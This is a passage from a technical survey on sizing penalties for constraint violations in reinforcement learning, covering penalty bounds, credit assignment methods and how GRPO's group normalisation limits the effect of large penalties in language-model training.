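where D, the diameter, is the longest time that an episode can take on average under any policy that eventually finishes. K, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. The reasoning is that a less safe policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min) · D in rewards. If it also raises the failure probability by at least K, a penalty of M costs it at least M · K. Long episodes and weak control therefore both call for larger penalties.

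The formula has problems as a way to set the penalty. Read literally, K is zero whenever two different routes are equally safe. The theorem also states that any penalty below the Minmax value leads to unsafe behaviour whatever the rewards, which is too strong. For example, an agent choosing between a goal worth 1 and a hazard worth −0.5 will pick the goal, although the formula gives a penalty of 1.

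In practice, the agent estimates its own penalty as the gap between the highest and lowest values that its critic has predicted so far. The estimate depends partly on its own earlier values, since each failure lowers the critic's predictions and so raises the penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this method in a gridworld with a pool of lava. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -0.1 for each step, and a random action replaces the agent's choice with probability 0.25. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones produced policies that ended in the lava and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed.

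As the probability of a random action was raised from 0 to 0.5, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but it still fell into the lava more often. It starts next to the lava, where one random action can be fatal whatever the policy, so no penalty can eliminate the risk. In a harder navigation task with continuous movement, the learned penalty led to far fewer collisions than two constrained-learning methods with their cost limit set to zero, but also to a lower task reward.

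### Policies that keep some randomness

An entropy bonus gives every action a nonzero probability, so no finite penalty is exact when training includes such a bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that a large enough penalty can still push the probability of every unsafe action below any chosen level. In the ten-step example with a bonus of weight w, the optimal p₃ is roughly e^(−(M−1)/w). Keeping p₃ below one in a million requires an M of about 15 when w is 1 and about 139 when w is 10.

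If the trained agent always takes its most likely action, a finite penalty is enough to enforce the constraint. In the ten-step example, the threshold is 1, whatever the weight of the bonus. Larger problems need a larger penalty because the agent can also collect the bonus in later steps. In a gridworld with a cliff, a large enough bonus outweighed any fixed penalty, so a designer who raises the bonus has to raise the penalty too.

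The bonus does help safety by steering the agent away from states where few safe actions remain, since such states leave less room for randomness. *Viability of Future Actions* reports that a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot withstood stronger random disturbances when trained with a larger bonus, even though the training included no disturbances.

### Forbidden actions that rarely cause a violation

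The less often a risky action violates the constraint, the larger the penalty must be to deter it. Suppose a shortcut adds g to the return and causes a violation with probability ε. If each violation incurs a penalty M, the shortcut's expected penalty is Mε, so taking it lowers the expected penalized return only if M exceeds g/ε. For a gain of 1 and a violation probability of 1 in 1,000, M must exceed 1,000.

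*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses nearly the same example to argue that AI agents with access to tools need hard limits enforced while they run. In Besanson's version, the risky action earns G only if no violation occurs, so it is preferable when ε < G/(G + M). With a gain of 1 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of violation, the penalty M must exceed 999 to make the risky action worse than the safe one. Besanson concludes that a finite penalty cannot, in general, replace a hard constraint.

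Because ε is chosen after M, for any penalty there is some environment in which violations are rare enough to make the risky action worthwhile. When ε is fixed, a large enough penalty does work, so the example does not contradict Massiani and colleagues. It is a good reason not to rely on one standard penalty for every task, or on any penalty when nobody knows how rare the violations are. Besanson thinks many regulated uses of AI agents are like this, with rare breaches and an immediate benefit from the forbidden action.

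A finite penalty can fail even in a single environment if the agent can choose how much risk to take. Suppose a drone flying close to the edge of its corridor gains √ε points when its probability of leaving the corridor is ε. If leaving incurs a penalty of M points, the drone maximizes its expected return at ε = 1/(4M²), which is a risk of 1 in 40,000 when M = 100. No finite M brings the risk to zero, because the gain per unit of risk grows without limit as the risk shrinks.

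Even then, a penalty limits the risk that a good policy will take. Let R_max be the highest possible return and R_safe the return of some feasible policy. If another policy violates the constraint with probability q and still has at least as high a penalised return, then R_max − Mq must be at least R_safe, so

q ≤ (R_max − R_safe) / M

In the ten-step example with M = 100, this gives (10 − 9)/100, or 1%. The bound assumes undiscounted returns, but it holds in stochastic environments and for neural-network policies. The policy does not have to be optimal, as long as it scores at least as well as the feasible one.

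All these results require that a feasible policy exists. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason under a worst-case cost limit, considers the limit as the penalty grows without bound. If the best policy's value stays finite in that limit, the policy has zero probability of violating the constraint. If no policy can satisfy the constraint, every policy's value falls to minus infinity and the guarantee no longer holds.

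The paper suggests setting the cost limit using correct answers from a model trained by imitation. The designer measures the highest running-average cost in each answer and sets the limit at a high percentile of these costs, so that most answers satisfy it. Many questions therefore have a feasible answer, but some may not, so it is safer to check that every question has at least one.

### When the constraint allows some risk

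Fixed penalties suit hard constraints better than constraints that tolerate a little risk. Suppose the ten-step example allows a violation in 1% of episodes. The best permitted policy has p₃ = 0.01, but step 3 contributes p₃(1 − M) to the penalised return. That term is highest at p₃ = 1 if M is below 1 and at p₃ = 0 if M is above 1. At M = 1, every value of p₃ is equally good, so no fixed M makes p₃ = 0.01 the unique optimum.

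Massiani and colleagues describe a similar case with two actions. The safe action earns nothing, while the risky one earns a reward and leads to failure. They treat this as a single decision, with a discount factor of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk. A policy that takes the risky action with probability θ has an expected reward of 0.1θ and a risk of 0.1θ, so the best permitted value of θ is 0.1. Subtracting a penalty M changes the objective to

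0.1θ · (1 − 0.1M)

The best θ is 1 when M < 10 and 0 when M > 10. At M = 10 the objective is zero for every θ, so the correct policy ties with one that always fails. The theory of CMDPs guarantees that such a penalty exists, but not that a learning algorithm will pick the correct policy among those tied.

*Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) gives an example in which no fixed penalty M makes the best permitted action even tie for best. The paper's planning algorithm lets the limit on failure probability depend on the expected reward, and in the example the limit is 0.004 times that reward. Of the three actions, a₃ is too risky and a₂ is the best permitted choice. With a fixed penalty, the agent picks a₃ if M is below 125 and the less rewarding a₁ if M is above 125. The invented figures below show the same switch.

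| Action | Reward | Failure probability | Permitted probability | Score at M = 100 | Score at M = 125 | Score at M = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 10 | 0% | 4% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| a₂ | 14 | 4% | 5.6% | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| a₃ | 60 | 40% | 24% | 20 | 10 | 0 |

An agent that may choose at random could do better than a₂. Taking a₃ a fifth of the time and a₁ otherwise would earn 20 with a failure probability of 8%, exactly the permitted level. But at M = 125 every mixture of a₁ and a₃ scores 10, so the penalized score does not favor this one.

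Ayton and Williams mention a workaround by Geibel and Wysotzki, who solved the problem repeatedly and reduced M for as long as the resulting policy stayed within the risk limit. The workaround requires measuring the failure probability after every attempt, and in the example would still never find a₂.

Penalising only the risk above the permitted level solves the problem in principle. In the ten-step example, subtracting M · max(0, p₃ − 0.01) makes p₃ = 0.01 the best choice for any M above 1. But the agent doesn't know p₃ and has to estimate it from episodes. In a batch of 64, one violation gives an estimate of 1.6%, which is over the limit, while no violations give 0%. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* points out that such penalties normally need separate estimates of the constraint's value and its gradient, which can bias the updates. Earlier methods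 reduced the bias by using extra samples or carrying information over from previous updates. The penalty M · V avoids this problem because its average is M times the violation probability.

### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements in deep learning. Their example is to minimize cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, where cos(x) is about 0.87.

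Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty of weight c means minimising cos(x) + c · sin(x). The graph of this function curves downwards for every c, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range and never at π/6. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is well within the limit but where cos(x) is 1.

Their second argument is that tuning penalty weights takes a lot of computation. In one experiment, a small image classifier had to use no more than half of its connections, and finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target, though a finer search might have found one that did. A method that adjusts the weight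 during training reached the target with 15 of the 20 settings tested.

The third argument is about accountability. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas changing a stated limit is obvious. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must never produce unsafe responses. With a fixed penalty, the model may produce a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, even though nobody explicitly agreed to that tradeoff.

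They exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only violations of the limit. In the cosine example, adding c · max(0, sin(x) − 0.5) gives the correct answer for any c above √3 (about 1.73). A fixed penalty for exceeding the limit also works if it is above 0.87.

The penalised return R − M · V seems to belong to both groups. In a single episode, it penalises only a violation. On average, it puts a fixed weight on the violation probability, which is the form that Ramirez and colleagues criticise. The difference disappears when the permitted probability is zero, because a probability cannot be negative and so any violation probability above zero exceeds the limit. Similarly, if the limit on sin(x) in the cosine example is 0, every c above 1 gives the correct solution, x = 0.

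The cosine example therefore counts against using a fixed M for a chance constraint or a budget, but not against using a penalty for a zero-violation constraint, where Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty can be exact. Tuning is also easier in the zero-violation case, because with an exact penalty every M above the threshold has the same best policy, though *CSPO* warns that large weights can amplify gradient variance. In both tuning experiments, a weight could be too large as well as too small, because going beyond the target made the model worse or restricted it needlessly.

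The accountability argument applies equally to hard constraints. An engineer who lowers the penalty M from 1,000 to 100 to improve the reward may have weakened a safety requirement without recording it. Stating the permitted violation rate alongside M and reporting the measured rate after training would make the change visible.

### A procedure for choosing M

A designer can rarely calculate the smallest sufficient penalty exactly, but can usually find a range for it.

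1. Find a feasible policy and measure its return, R_safe. An existing controller or a simple hand-written rule will do. If nobody can find one, the constraint may be impossible to satisfy, and a larger penalty will not help.
2. Bound the gain from a violation by subtracting R_safe from the highest return that any episode could earn. Include rewards that the agent can still collect after the point of no return. If every step has a cost and a violation ends the episode, include the costs that the agent would avoid by failing early.
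3. Allow for chance. If the forbidden behaviour always causes a violation, M only has to exceed the gain. Otherwise, divide the gain by the highest violation probability that is acceptable.
4. Allow for delay. If training discounts rewards, measure the discounted gain from the moment when the agent passes the point of no return, and divide it by γ^k, where k is the number of steps until the penalty arrives. For the same gain, a delay of 20 steps at γ = 0.99 raises the required penalty by about 22%.
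5. Start near the lower end of the range and raise M only if tests show that it is too small, since a larger penalty also makes the gradient estimates noisier.

For example, a drone might earn up to 1 point in each of 200 steps, without discounting. An existing controller never leaves the altitude corridor and earns 150 points, so a violation can add at most 50. In still air, where the drone moves predictably, any penalty M above 50 makes leaving the corridor a net loss. In gusty wind, if the designer accepts a violation in at most 1 of every 1,000 episodes, the sufficient penalty rises to 50/0.001 = 50,000.

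That figure assumes the worst case, in which the drone could gain all 50 points by accepting a 0.1% risk. The true requirement is probably much lower, which is why the search should start near 50. The bound also falls as training finds better feasible policies. If one earns 190 points, the possible gain drops to 10 and the bound to 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the final violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test episodes in a row without a violation.

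If the trained drone still leaves the corridor too often, comparing its penalised return with the controller's shows whether M is too small. Suppose M is 500 and the drone earns 180 points but violates the constraint in 2% of episodes. Its penalised return is 180 − 10 = 170, compared with 150 for the controller. The penalty is too small because the riskier policy still scores higher, and M would have to exceed 30/0.02 = 1,500 to reverse the order. If the drone violates the constraint in 10% of episodes, its penalised return is 130. The controller already scores higher, so the fault lies in the training, which failed to find a policy that scores at least as well.

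## Why the blame reaches the wrong actions

A penalty can be large enough to make the best policy feasible and still fail in training. One common reason is credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each action contributed to an outcome. REINFORCE does not separate the contributions of individual actions within an episode, so a violation counts as heavily against harmless actions as against the one that caused it.

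If M = 100 in the ten-step example and the agent goes right six times in the first episode, including at step 3, the penalised return is 6 − 100 = −94. With a step size of 0.1, the logit for "right" falls by 4.7 at each step where the agent went right and rises by 4.7 at each step where it went left. At the six steps where it went right, the probability of "right" drops from 0.5 to about 0.009. The drop is correct at step 3, but going right at the other five steps earned a point each time and did no harm. At the four steps where the agent went left, "right" becomes almost certain, which happens to be the better choice, although the episode gave no evidence of this.

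The same problem arises in much larger systems. *SWE-MeM* (2026), a paper on coding agents, warns that training on the final outcome alone may penalise appropriate steps in failed runs.

### What averaging costs

In REINFORCE's defence, these errors cancel on average, as they do at step 7 of the ten-step example. They cancel however long the delay between mistake and penalty, and without any assumption about which actions matter. A method that uses such an assumption to select the action to blame may select the wrong one every time, and more data would not correct the error.

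The drawback is the number of episodes needed. In the ten-step example, take any step other than step 3, at the start of training. One episode gives the gradient estimate G · (a − 0.5), where G is the penalised return and a is 1 for right and 0 for left. Since (a − 0.5)² is always 0.25, the variance of the estimate is 0.25 · E[G²] − 0.25². The true gradient is 0.25. Dividing the variance by the square of this gives the number of episodes, n, at which the standard error equals the true gradient:

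n = 4 · E[G²] − 1

E[G²] is the squared mean of G plus its variance. The mean is 5 − M/2. The nine innocent steps contribute 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 to the variance, and step 3, which adds either 0 or 1 − M to the return, contributes (M − 1)²/4. This gives

n = (M − 10)² + (M − 1)² + 8

Subtracting the mean return as a baseline removes the first term.

| Penalty size M | Episodes without a baseline | Episodes with a mean baseline |
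|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 9 |
| 2 | 73 | 9 |
| 10 | 89 | 89 |
| 100 | 17,909 | 9,809 |

Without a baseline, training with a penalty of M = 2 takes fewer episodes than training with no penalty, because the penalty brings the mean return closer to zero. At M = 10 the mean return is exactly zero, so a baseline changes nothing. For large penalties, the number of episodes needed grows with the square of M, and a baseline reduces it by only about half.

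Even after n episodes, the estimate has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. With M = 100, a mean baseline and a batch of 64, the standard error is about 3.1, or 12 times the true gradient, and the update at a step that plays no part in the violation points the wrong way in about 47% of batches. At step 3 the true gradient is −24.75, and the standard error is smaller than its magnitude after a single episode. The policy therefore learns to avoid "right" at step 3 almost immediately, while its other nine probabilities move more or less at random.

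A simulator can run 9,800 ten-step episodes in moments, but if each episode were one day of heating a real building, they would take 27 years. The noise falls as violations become rarer. Once p₃ drops to 1%, an innocent step whose probability is still 0.5 needs only about 400 episodes with a baseline. By then, though, the early updates may have pushed some innocent steps to extreme probabilities, from which they recover slowly.

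The formula gives another reason to start with a small penalty. With a mean baseline, M = 2 needs about a thousandth as many episodes as M = 100, and it is still large enough for this example.

### What the usual remedies fix

Reward-to-go does not help when the penalty arrives at the end of the episode. Jang (2026) points out in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that with a single reward at the end, the reward-to-go at every step equals the full return, so it makes no difference whether the algorithm treats a language model's answer as one action or as thousands. In the ten-step example, reward-to-go makes step 7 slightly worse, raising the number of episodes from 17,909 to 19,219. This happens because it drops the task rewards from earlier steps, which had offset a little of the penalty.

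Jang also explains why long episodes can add to the noise. When every action's term includes the same return, the variance of the sum of these terms includes a covariance for each pair of actions. The number of pairs grows with the square of the episode's length, so in the worst case the variance does too.

If the penalty is applied at step 3 instead of at the end, later steps are no longer blamed for it. Step 7 then needs only 19 episodes without a baseline. The change doesn't help steps 1 and 2, because the penalty still comes after them.

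Discounting reduces an action's blame according to how long before the penalty it occurred, whether or not it caused the violation. With γ = 0.9 and the penalty at the end, the last step gets about twice as much blame as step 3, even though step 3 caused the violation. The errors at the last step still cancel on average, but the correct signal at step 3 is about half what it would be without discounting.

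*Hindsight-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023) illustrates this with a gridworld in which picking up a diamond earns 20 points, stepping into fire loses 100 and every move loses 1. The agent receives only the total, at the end of the episode. In the paper's example, it walks through fire three times, then picks up a diamond and reaches the goal. The total is heavily negative, so an ordinary policy-gradient update makes every action less likely. With discounting, the update discourages the move onto the diamond more than the moves into the fire, because the diamond came later, even though picking it up was the best action available in that square.

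A critic can do better if its input shows whether the violation has happened. Suppose instead that the critic receives only the step number and the penalty arrives at the end. At step 7, its estimate includes an expected penalty of 50, because the penalty is 100 for the half of episodes that have already failed and 0 for the rest. Subtracting this estimate from the observed return leaves an error of about −50 in violating episodes and +50 in feasible ones. The errors cancel on average, but about 10,000 episodes are still needed.

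Using one-step temporal-difference errors with the same critic removes the noise at step 7 but creates a worse problem. The critic's estimate at step 4 is the same whichever way the agent went at step 3, so the error at step 3 contains only the task reward, which is +0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "left", and the whole penalty appears in the error at step 10. The policy therefore learns to go right at step 3 and violate the constraint, and it does so more reliably with more data.

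The next table compares these options for M = 100. The critics are fully trained, and the counts leave out the episodes needed to train them.

| Method | Episodes for step 1 | Episodes for step 7 | Average push on "right" at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole return | 17,909 | 17,909 | Down |
| Reward-to-go, penalty at the end | 17,909 | 19,219 | Down |
| Reward-to-go, penalty at step 3 | 17,909 | 19 | Down |
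| Critic with step number only, observed returns, penalty at the end | 9,809 | 10,003 | Down |
| Critic with step number only, one-step errors, penalty at the end | 1 | 1 | Up |
| Critic that also receives a record of the violation, one-step errors | 1 | 1 | Down |

In the last row, the critic's estimate drops as soon as the agent goes right at step 3, so only that action gets the blame. Adding such a record to the input is a form of state augmentation. If the agent receives the penalty at step 3, the step number is enough.

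PPO usually adds up the one-step errors from an action onward, multiplying the error k steps later by λ^k. With λ = 0.95 and the step-number critic, about 70% of the penalty reaches step 3 and all of it reaches step 10. The average update at step 3 is then in the right direction, but late actions again get more of the penalty.

### An agent with one prompt penalty and one late penalty

Windisch, Gallien and Schwarzlmüller (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning for complex evaluation of one-loop diagrams*, trained an agent on a task with both kinds of constraint. Some integrals in particle physics require a path through a plane from the origin to a fixed endpoint. The path must not cross a curve called a branch cut, and it must pass two points, called poles, on the correct side. The program can check for a crossing after every step, but it can check the poles only when the path is complete.

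With the branch cut alone, PPO succeeded in 93% to 96% of cases across three settings. With the poles included, the best of 720 settings reached 27.8%. Windisch and colleagues attribute the drop to the delay, which makes it hard to tell which step earned the final reward or punishment.

They then shortened the delay by requiring the agent only to reach the edge of a box around the branch cut, where a fixed procedure completed the path and checked the poles. The best success rate rose to about 47%. The procedure also made the task easier, which weakens the evidence that the shorter delay caused the improvement. In some cases it tried both ways round the box and accepted whichever worked.

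Another possible explanation is that the agent's inputs included its position, the positions of the poles and whether it had left the region inside the cut, but not the side on which its path had passed each pole. The critic therefore lacked this information, as the step-number critic did. The policy lacked it too, so it would have had trouble choosing the right side even with perfect credit assignment. A larger penalty could not have supplied the missing information. In the runs with the box, the penalty for a failed path was already 50,000 points, compared with 10 for hitting the branch cut.

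### The point of no return

The action just before a violation may be correct, even though it is the obvious one to blame. Suppose a drone climbs so fast that it can no longer stop below the ceiling of its altitude corridor. It brakes as hard as it can for three steps and still crosses the ceiling. Braking was the right choice at each step. The mistake came earlier, while the drone could still have stopped in time.

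The blame for a violation belongs to the actions that raised its probability. Suppose this probability is 2% at the start of the episode, one burst of throttle raises it to 30%, a second raises it to 100%, and it stays there during the three braking steps. With M = 100, the two bursts deserve 28 and 70 points of blame, and braking deserves none. The shares add up to 98, which is the full penalty minus the 2 points expected at the start. REINFORCE without a baseline assigns 100 points to each of the five actions. In windy weather, some of the rise in risk would come from gusts rather than actions.

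These probabilities depend on the current policy. If the drone has never learned to brake, every fast climb ends in a violation, so even perfect credit assignment under that policy would blame the climb. The real problem might be that the drone doesn't know how to brake, but you couldn't tell this from any episode.

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define the point of no return independently of the current policy. They call a state a dead-end if a bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does next. To find dead-ends, they train a value function on a separate problem, with a reward of −1 for a bad outcome, 0 for everything else and no discounting. This is the penalty with M = 1 and no task reward. If the value function is exact, the negative of an action's value is the lowest probability of a bad outcome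 that the agent can achieve after taking that action. A state is then a dead-end if and only if every action there has a value of −1.

In the toy grid example Life-Gate, an agent that has entered a dead-end may wander for a random number of steps before it reaches a "death gate". The states next to the dead-ends matter most because they may offer the last chance to escape.

When applied to intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, the method estimated that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died had reduced their chances of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. These figures come from neural networks fitted to past records. Nobody tested them by changing a treatment, and doctors may have had reasons for their choices that the records omit.

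*My FAULT* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. It uses a separate language model to read each failed run and mark the "decisive error step", the earliest step whose correction would most likely have turned failure into success. It also measures how evenly each training method spreads credit over a run, from 0 (all on one step) to 1 (an even spread). Its own method scores 0.29, while GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state, scores 0.72. Concentrating blame helps only if it falls on the right step, so the paper also checks each method's ranking of the steps against the language model's choice, though that choice can be wrong.

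### How shared weights spread the blame

When the policy is a neural network, misplaced blame also spreads to similar states, because an update that makes an action less likely in one state usually makes it less likely in states like it.

A small change to the ten-step example shows the effect. Let each logit be the sum of a parameter of its own and one parameter shared by all ten steps, all starting at 0. With M = 100, the expected gradient of the shared parameter is the sum of the ten separate gradients:

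9 × 0.25 − 24.75 = −22.5

The penalty at step 3 outweighs the rewards at the other nine steps, so the shared parameter falls, which lowers all ten probabilities. With exact gradients and a small learning rate, the probability of "right" at the other nine steps drops from 0.5 to about 0.16 and starts to recover only when p₃ has fallen to about 0.014. Larger batches would not prevent this drop, because sampling noise does not cause it.

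Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured the effect in language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers to each maths question and kept the question if some were right and some wrong. For each question they kept, they made a single GRPO update, starting from the same weights each time, and checked whether the correct answers had become more likely. For many questions the correct answers gained little, and for some they became less likely. The gains were often several times larger when they trained only on the correct answers.

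On the questions with the smallest gains, the wrong answers tended to be nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a wrong answer the same negative weight, including tokens in reasoning that a correct answer shares. According to the paper's theory, interference should be greatest where the model's representations of the correct and wrong answers are most alike.

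Penalizing wrong answers was still useful overall, since training only on correct answers reduced one model's average performance by 1.3%. Lowering the penalty on the wrong-answer tokens that did most to make correct answers less likely improved results on maths benchmarks for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

### Credit in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares two probabilities for each action. One is the policy's probability of taking the action, π. The other is the hindsight probability, h, which is the chance that the agent took this action given how the episode turned out. If the two are equal, the outcome says nothing about the action, and the action deserves no credit or blame. Velu and colleagues use a version that weights the return Z by

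1 − π / h

In the ten-step example, suppose the outcome is whether a violation occurred. The agent went right at step 7 in half of the violating episodes, so h = π = 0.5 and the weight is 0. It went right at step 3 in all of them, so h = 1 and the weight is 0.5. With M = 100, "right" gets −50 at step 3 and, correctly, 0 at step 7. If h depends on the exact return instead, "right" at step 7 gets a little blame. In a violating episode where the agent went right six times, it gets −9.4, compared with −94 under REINFORCE.

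In practice the agent has to learn h, usually with a second network, while the policy keeps changing. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) found on small tasks that the learned hindsight probabilities did not keep up well with these changes. With exact probabilities, the method could clearly outperform an ordinary policy gradient on every task.

*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on 32 Atari games. A direct implementation barely learned. An improved version did better than a standard actor-critic method on 10 games, about the same on 8 and worse on 12. On the remaining 2, it never rose above random play. The hindsight network mostly learned to credit recent actions and ignore older ones. On one game, cutting off the returns after five steps worked as well as the learned credit, but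 on another the learned credit beat every fixed cut-off tried.

Their most relevant finding for penalties is that negative returns can drive the policy to the action that the hindsight network rates least likely. Early in training, the network's predictions do not yet depend on the outcome, so a positive return pulls the policy towards them and a negative return pushes it away, until that action has all the probability. They reproduced the problem on FrozenLake, a small grid in which the agent must cross ice without falling into holes. With a penalty of −1 for falling in, a version without a critic learned to avoid the holes but never crossed the ice. Replacing each reward with a critic's one-step error fixed this, but because the fix depends on the critic, it may fail if nothing in the critic's input reflects the violation.

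Velu and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the instability of dividing one learned probability by another. Their method, H-DICE, estimates the ratio π/h indirectly and keeps it between 0 and 1. It reached the maximum reward on the smaller fire-and-diamond grid, where PPO converged to a worse policy. It also outperformed PPO on a larger grid, a lunar-landing task and two simulated robots, and did about as well as PPO on two other robots. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

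It is less clear that more accurate blame explains these gains. In one square, moving left leads into fire and moving right leads to a diamond. If the agent moves right and the episode later ends with a return of −100, dividing the learned probabilities gives a ratio of about 4, which turns the negative return into credit for the harmless move. H-DICE's ratio is 0.14, so the move still gets 86% of the blame. Because H-DICE's ratio never exceeds 1, it can't turn a negative return into credit, and the diamond in the example episode would still count against the agent unless a later step re-centred the advantages. Velu and colleagues also expect the method to work poorly when returns take only two values, because the hindsight network then has little variation to learn from. A yes-or-no penalty in a task with little other reward produces nearly that situation.

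Since then, most new work has been on language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of credit assignment, counts 56 core methods, including a family of hindsight methods. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) explains that exact hindsight probabilities are hard to obtain for a language model because they require either many alternative continuations from the same point or an additional model.

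*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training an additional model. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the language model's prompt, then measures the probability the model gives each past action. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, HCAPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rate rose from 66.1% to 73.8%. The extra scoring took about 8% of training time.

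These gains come from separating useful actions from useless ones in successful runs. HCAPO multiplies its hindsight ratio by the return, so the ratio has no effect in a failed run if that run's return is 0. A penalty of −M would be worse, because the actions that best fit a successful outcome have the highest ratios and would therefore get the most blame. To handle violations, the method would have to condition on the violation instead of on success.

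*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested whether the outcome information itself helps. It continued training a small model for six updates, either with hindsight information or with those fields left blank. Successes on 128 tasks fell from 77 to 70 with the information and from 77 to 72 without it. The test used one random seed, and few groups of runs had rewards that differed, so it was too small to rule out a useful effect. It also did not reproduce HCAPO exactly.

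*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest of these results. It shows that when actions have predictable effects and success depends only on the current state, the hindsight ratio h/π equals the probability of success after the action divided by the probability before it. The algorithm pools eight runs of the same task, merges identical states and estimates each state's probability of success from what happened next. It credits each action with the change in the logarithm of this probability, then compares that credit with the credit for other actions from the same state. The calculation takes less than 0.1% of the running time.

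| ALFWorld success rate | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4% | 80.4% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 73.4% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% |
| GraphHCA | 95.7% | 96.9% |

All the figures are averages over three seeds, and the HCAPO results match those in its own paper. GRPO's score for the larger model differs by about 4 points between the two papers, so small gaps between methods mean little. The gap between GRPO and GraphHCA is more than 20 points, which is much too large for such a difference to explain.

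Unlike HCAPO's ratio, GraphHCA's credit also distinguishes between actions in failed runs. Suppose the state in the ten-step example recorded whether a violation had occurred, and success meant avoiding one. The probability of success would then rise from 0.5 to 1 after "left" at step 3, and fall from 0.5 to 0 after "right". With the algorithm's floor of 0.01 and ignoring its discount, the credit would be about +0.7 for "left", −3.9 for "right", and zero for the other steps.

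But the state in the example is only the step number, so the algorithm would merge violating and feasible episodes at step 4, estimate the same probability of success for both, and find no difference between left and right at step 3. The penalty would then affect the update only through the term that GraphHCA takes from GRPO, which gives every action in the episode the same blame.

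## Penalties under group-normalised rewards in language-model training

GRPO rescales the rewards for each question before using them to update the policy, which removes most of a large penalty's size. It therefore doesn't meet the assumption behind the penalty sizes worked out so far, which is that a violation subtracts M from the return and the update grows with M.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

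For each question, GRPO works through five steps:

1. The model samples a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, less M if the answer violates the constraint.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation.
5. Every token in an answer receives that answer's score as its advantage, and the policy update then proceeds much as in PPO.

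Step 3 is an ordinary baseline, but step 4 changes the effect of a penalty. Suppose four of eight answers are correct (reward 1), three are wrong (reward 0) and one violates the constraint (reward −M). With M = 10, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 3.53, so the violating answer scores (−10 + 0.75)/3.53, or about −2.62.

| Penalty size M | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Violating answer | Gap between correct and wrong |
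|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
| 10 | +0.50 | +0.21 | −2.62 | 0.28 |
| 100 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 | 0.03 |

Raising M from 10 to 100 increases the punishment by less than 1% but removes about nine-tenths of the gap that trains the model to prefer correct answers. Without step 4, the violating answer's score would go from −9.25 to −88, and the gap would stay at 1. The ratio of penalty to task reward is the same with or without step 4. But the division in that step fixes the overall size of the scores, so a larger penalty shrinks the task signal instead of adding much to the punishment.

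In a group of eight, no penalty can push a lone violator's normalised score below −√7, or about −2.65. The eight scores sum to 0 and their squares sum to 8. If the violator scores −z, the other seven scores sum to z, and their squares sum to at least z²/7. So z² + z²/7 is at most 8, and z² is at most 7. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) gives the general limit, √(G − 1) for a group of G answers. Some implementations divide by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, and a formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) then puts the lone violator at −2.47. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the scores depend only on the sign of the reward difference.

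When M is large, the punishment for a violation depends mainly on how many other answers in the group also violate the constraint. In a group of eight, a single violator receives a normalised reward of about −2.65, four violators receive −1 each, and seven receive only −0.38 each.

This may seem acceptable for a hard constraint, because the model learns to avoid violations from groups that mix violating and feasible answers, and still gets the full task signal from groups without violations. The task signal therefore recovers as violations become rarer. If 12.5% of answers violate the constraint, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain a violation, but at 1% only about 8% do.

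Normalisation causes the most trouble when violations are rare. Without it, a large enough M deters the model from using even a shortcut that always earns slightly more than the safe answer before the penalty and violates the constraint only once in 1,000 uses. Under GRPO, if the model uses the shortcut in half of its answers, about 996 groups in 1,000 contain no violation, and in nearly all of those the shortcut scores higher. The other four groups cannot outweigh them, because the limit on scores also limits how far each group can move the policy. GRPO therefore moves the policy towards the shortcut whatever the value of M.

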